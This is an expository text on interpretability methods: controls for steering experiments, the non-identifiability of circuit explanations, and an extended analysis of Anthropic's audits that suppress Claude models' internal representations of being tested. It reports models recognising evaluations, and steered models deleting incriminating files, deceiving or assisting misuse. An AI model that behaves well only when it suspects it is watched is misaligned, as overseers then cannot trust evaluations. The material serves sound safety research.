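The first check is to add random vectors of equal size at the same layer and positions. Models often notice random vectors less than meaningful ones, so the observer should also add a vector for an unrelated concept. Suppose 97% of unaltered forks end on B, compared with 60% after adding the direction for C and 85% after adding an unrelated vector of the same size. If the effects of the disturbance and of the direction's content add up, the disturbance accounts for about 12 points of the 37-point drop and the content for the other 25. The effects may also interact, as components do in patching experiments, so this division is rough.

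An altered-text control tests whether the model is reacting to the text it has written. The observer copies the text of an altered fork, up to just before the model rechecks its answer, into an unaltered fork. The software must recompute the keys and values of the copied tokens, because the old cache still contains effects of the altered activation. If the new forks recheck just as often, the text is enough to explain the reaction. A second version of the control puts the content in the text from the start, for example as a sentence in favour of C. If this causes as much rechecking as the vector does, the model is probably responding to unexpected content and not to the change in its activations itself.

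The observer can also compare the model's reports with its behaviour. The observer starts two copies of each altered fork, one that continues undisturbed and one that receives the question, and does the same with unaltered forks to measure false reports. Asking which sentence was altered, with "none" as a permitted answer, avoids a general bias towards "yes". If the forks whose questioned copies report a change also recheck more in their undisturbed copies, detection and behaviour are probably linked. If those forks still end on C, the model detected the change without resisting it, as the fine-tuned models did.

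Reactions in the undisturbed copies must be measured without asking the model a question, for example by recording how often it backtracks or how long it continues. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models notice tampering with their own answers, likewise records their unprompted reactions. The prompts for these copies must not include a warning about interventions, because a warning can create the behaviour the observer wants to measure. When McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of steered responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%.

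## Arguing from the inspected run to the unperturbed model

Suppose the observer in the running example has finished the inspection. The probe identifies settled states on new questions, and adding a direction for option C makes many forks switch from B to C. The observer could now make claims ranging from "the activations contain the answer" to "this model usually decides before it finishes reasoning", and these need very different evidence.

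### Five claims of rising strength

| Claim | Evidence needed | Observer effect or bias | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe on the frozen model predicts the property on new questions | The probe works out the answer itself, or a question to the model creates it | Shuffled labels, random copies of the network, a reader that sees only the text |
| Changing it can change the output | Altered forks end differently from unaltered ones | The disturbance causes the change, whatever its content | Random and unrelated directions of the same size |
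| The output depends on it | Removing the information from ordinary runs changes the output | The replacement value does damage of its own, or later layers repair the loss | Several replacement values, patching in both directions, a log of later layers |
| The model normally works this way | The proposed mechanism predicts new interventions and unaltered runs better than its rivals do | The patch uses a hidden pathway, or a flexible map supplies the mechanism | Hidden-pathway tests, new questions, the same tests for rival explanations |
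| This happens at a given rate in ordinary use | Measurements on a random sample of ordinary runs, with an error range | The condition selects unusual runs, or the model recognises a test and behaves differently | Random inspection of silent runs, weighting, realistic inputs |

The claims about the unperturbed model get progressively stronger, but the tests for them are not strictly ordered. Steering along a dormant direction can change the output even when that direction carries no information, and self-repair can make a component that the model normally uses look unimportant.

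The size of the effect from adding a direction also doesn't measure how often that direction decides the answer in ordinary runs. If adding the direction for C lowers the share of forks ending on B from 97% to 60%, the 37-point drop depends on the length of the added vector. A longer vector might produce a 60-point drop, even though the unperturbed model is the same.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

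An explanation of how a model normally works may also not be identifiable. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

A small example shows how this can fail. A network receives two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). It has four hidden units:

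h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

The network's score is ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄), and it answers 1 if the score exceeds 0.25. If an observer deletes h₃ and h₄, the network still gets every answer right, and the observer may conclude that it computes "at least one, but not both". If another observer deletes h₁ and h₂, the network also gets every answer right, and that observer may conclude that it computes "only a, or only b". In this example, comparing scores would show that each explanation leaves out half of the computation, because when the answer is 1, the full network scores 1 and each half scores 0.5.

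Méloux and colleagues searched for rival explanations of a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, each of which gave every right answer on its own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

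They also worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

Some of these explanations probably differ very little, because any difference in neurons or connections counts as a new circuit. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

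All these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible function can take the place of the matrix that DAS uses to match an activation to an algorithm's variables. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

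- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, computed in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each activation comes from only one input, so the map itself can recover that input and calculate any variable in the algorithm. After the observer replaces a variable's value, the inverse map can choose an activation that makes the network give the required output. The interventions in the proof use only values that arise from actual inputs or from other such interventions, so restricting an experiment to realistic values does not avoid the problem.

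The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, if one ignores rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly maps different inputs to different internal states. But some language models can fail to meet the requirement that every output be reachable.

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used the indirect object identification task and an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the two names. With a flexible non-linear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters also matched the algorithm to some degree, although they cannot do the task. These networks fall outside the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task, but they strengthen the practical warning that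 a high score can come almost entirely from the map.

Linear maps gave more informative results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. One reply to the theorem is therefore to allow only linear maps, which assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly. There is good evidence that models store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear explanation here but say they cannot justify the preference formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they may also have learned part of it. In Liu and Chen's tests, DAS relied on planted pathways even though it was linear.

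Another reply is that a real explanation should work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This reply is more useful to an observer because it leads to a test. In the running example, the observer can choose the type of map in advance, train it on some questions, and test it on questions with different topics and answers. Fitting the same type of map to random copies of the model then shows how much accuracy the map can produce by itself.

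Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. An observer who wants to steer a model can accept this, because two explanations that support the same successful intervention are equally useful. The reply doesn't help someone who claims to have found the mechanism. That person has to either run an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results or report all the explanations that remain.

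Different descriptions of a network can both be correct, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks as machines that move between a fixed set of states. A network could fit that description and also be correctly described as a circuit.

### An audit of a model that recognises tests

In 2025, Anthropic had to consider what inspected runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed about its ordinary behaviour. The model behaved well in tests that tempted it to misbehave, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model, describes how Anthropic tried to find out by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested.

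The researchers chose 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on such tests during training. The researchers computed the last four vectors from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for "The following is a real scenario" from the one for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from one vector v at a time, at every token.

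They gave all ten feature vectors the same length, proportional to the average length of the residual stream. As a control, they steered along ten random features of that length. They set the strength α by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that did not seriously damage the text, and excluded responses that a classifier marked as garbled.

The main test had 100 artificial scenarios in which an AI assistant could gain from an unethical act, such as deleting evidence. The table also includes two other tests.

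| Test | Mentioned being tested, without steering | Misaligned, without steering | Misaligned, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the artificial scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The random features had a smaller effect on how often it did so and produced no misaligned actions. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering, and in over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios.

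In one case, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With a vector for "testing" suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal. Anthropic also notes that the model would usually discuss the deletion first, but the steered model did not, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

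The researchers also suppressed the vectors during longer conversations in which another AI model played the user and tried to draw out bad behaviour. They used 50 sets of instructions and had to reduce the strength of the suppression to keep the text coherent. Suppressing several of the vectors increased the behaviour that the auditing model flagged, and the largest effects were well above those of the random features.

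### How far the result reaches

The audit gives good evidence that changing these activations can change the model's behaviour in some tests. The control with random features makes it unlikely that any disturbance of that size would do the same, but it used only ten features. Even if a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions, ten random ones would all fail to do so about 6% of the time. The control is also a poor match for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not give those vectors the same length.

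It is less clear that the behaviour depends on recognising a test. Anthropic concludes that it partly does, but acknowledges that the vectors may combine that recognition with something related to ethical behaviour. For example, the feature for fake or suspicious content also promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious". In a scenario about hiding fraud, suppressing this feature could make the model less sensitive to the wrongdoing as well as to the test. Steering along fraud features unrelated to tests would be a stricter control than steering along random features.

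To learn whether these features matter without steering, the researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, ten for each artificial scenario. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted which ones were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly, and more weakly still when measured on the prompt alone. This slightly supports the claim that the model normally works this way. However, the features explain little of the difference between good and bad responses, and Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism.

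The audit measured Y(u | do(Z = z − αv)), the model's behaviour in an artificial situation u with an altered activation. It did not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, which depends on Y(u′), the model's behaviour in a real situation u′. The two behaviours would match only if suppression changed everything that a real situation would change, and nothing else. The 8–9% rate is also the highest result from 14 vectors, so the same vector would probably produce a lower rate on new scenarios.

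The result also does not show that Sonnet 4.5 hides bad intentions during tests. As Anthropic points out, recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The zero for financial crimes, where the model rarely mentioned a test in the first place, is some evidence that its good behaviour does not depend entirely on recognising a test.

### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The main result, quoted in the blogger thezvi's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may assist misuse more readily in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in real use as well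 as in tests.

An observer could compare these explanations by measuring the suppressed representations during real attempts at misuse. If they are just as active there, suppression removes something that would also protect the model in real use, whereas activity only in tests would make Anthropic's first interpretation more likely. The commentary also suggests that steering may have reduced Opus 4.6's statements about tests more than its unspoken recognition of them. If so, a small change in behaviour would be weak evidence that recognition doesn't matter.

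In Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information than in earlier models, but still described the overall effect as modest. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. It is still unclear how much Sonnet 5's behaviour depends on this information.

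A positive control would make small effects easier to interpret. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when tested. Suppression should bring out the hidden behaviour in such a model, and if it doesn't, a small effect in an ordinary model proves little.

Rates in ordinary use are still difficult to estimate. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says it chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests and the results might not represent real situations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such recognition is more common than the company believes. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent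 Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Results from one model version may not apply to the next. In particular, using a monitor's signal in training may change what the monitor reads, so its accuracy must be measured again after training.

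### What an inspection report should state

A reader can judge an inspection only if the report gives enough detail to check the claim against the evidence. It should state:

1. The exact claim and the runs to which it applies, including the model version and the source of the prompts.
2. The number format, software, hardware and batch composition, with the results of the null tests for recording, pausing and forking.
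3. The condition that paused the runs, how the observer chose the threshold, the false-alarm rate per run, and the number of triggered and silent runs inspected.
4. The formula for any intervention, with its layer, token positions and size relative to ordinary activations.
5. The results at every strength tried. Anthropic says that it tuned the strength ad hoc and that more systematic methods would increase confidence in such experiments.
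6. The number of control directions, how the observer chose them, and the result for each one.
7. The number of probes, layers, vectors and conditions tried, and which choices the observer fixed before seeing the results.
8. The number of responses excluded at each setting, and how much the exclusions could matter.
9. The rival explanations that the tests could not rule out, and a result that would have counted against the preferred one.

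Excluding garbled responses can greatly affect the reported misalignment rate. Suppose a classifier marks 30 of 100 steered responses as garbled, and 6 of the remaining 70 are misaligned. The reported rate would be 8.6%. If the 30 excluded responses had been readable, the rate among all 100 could have been anywhere from 6% to 36%.

The conclusion should claim no more than the controls support. A conclusion for the running example, with invented numbers, could read: "In 200 paused runs on competition mathematics problems, adding the direction for C after layer 20 lowered the share of forks ending on B from 97% to 60%. Unrelated directions of the same size lowered it to 85%. The direction can change this model's answer on such problems. We did not test whether the model uses it when nobody intervenes."
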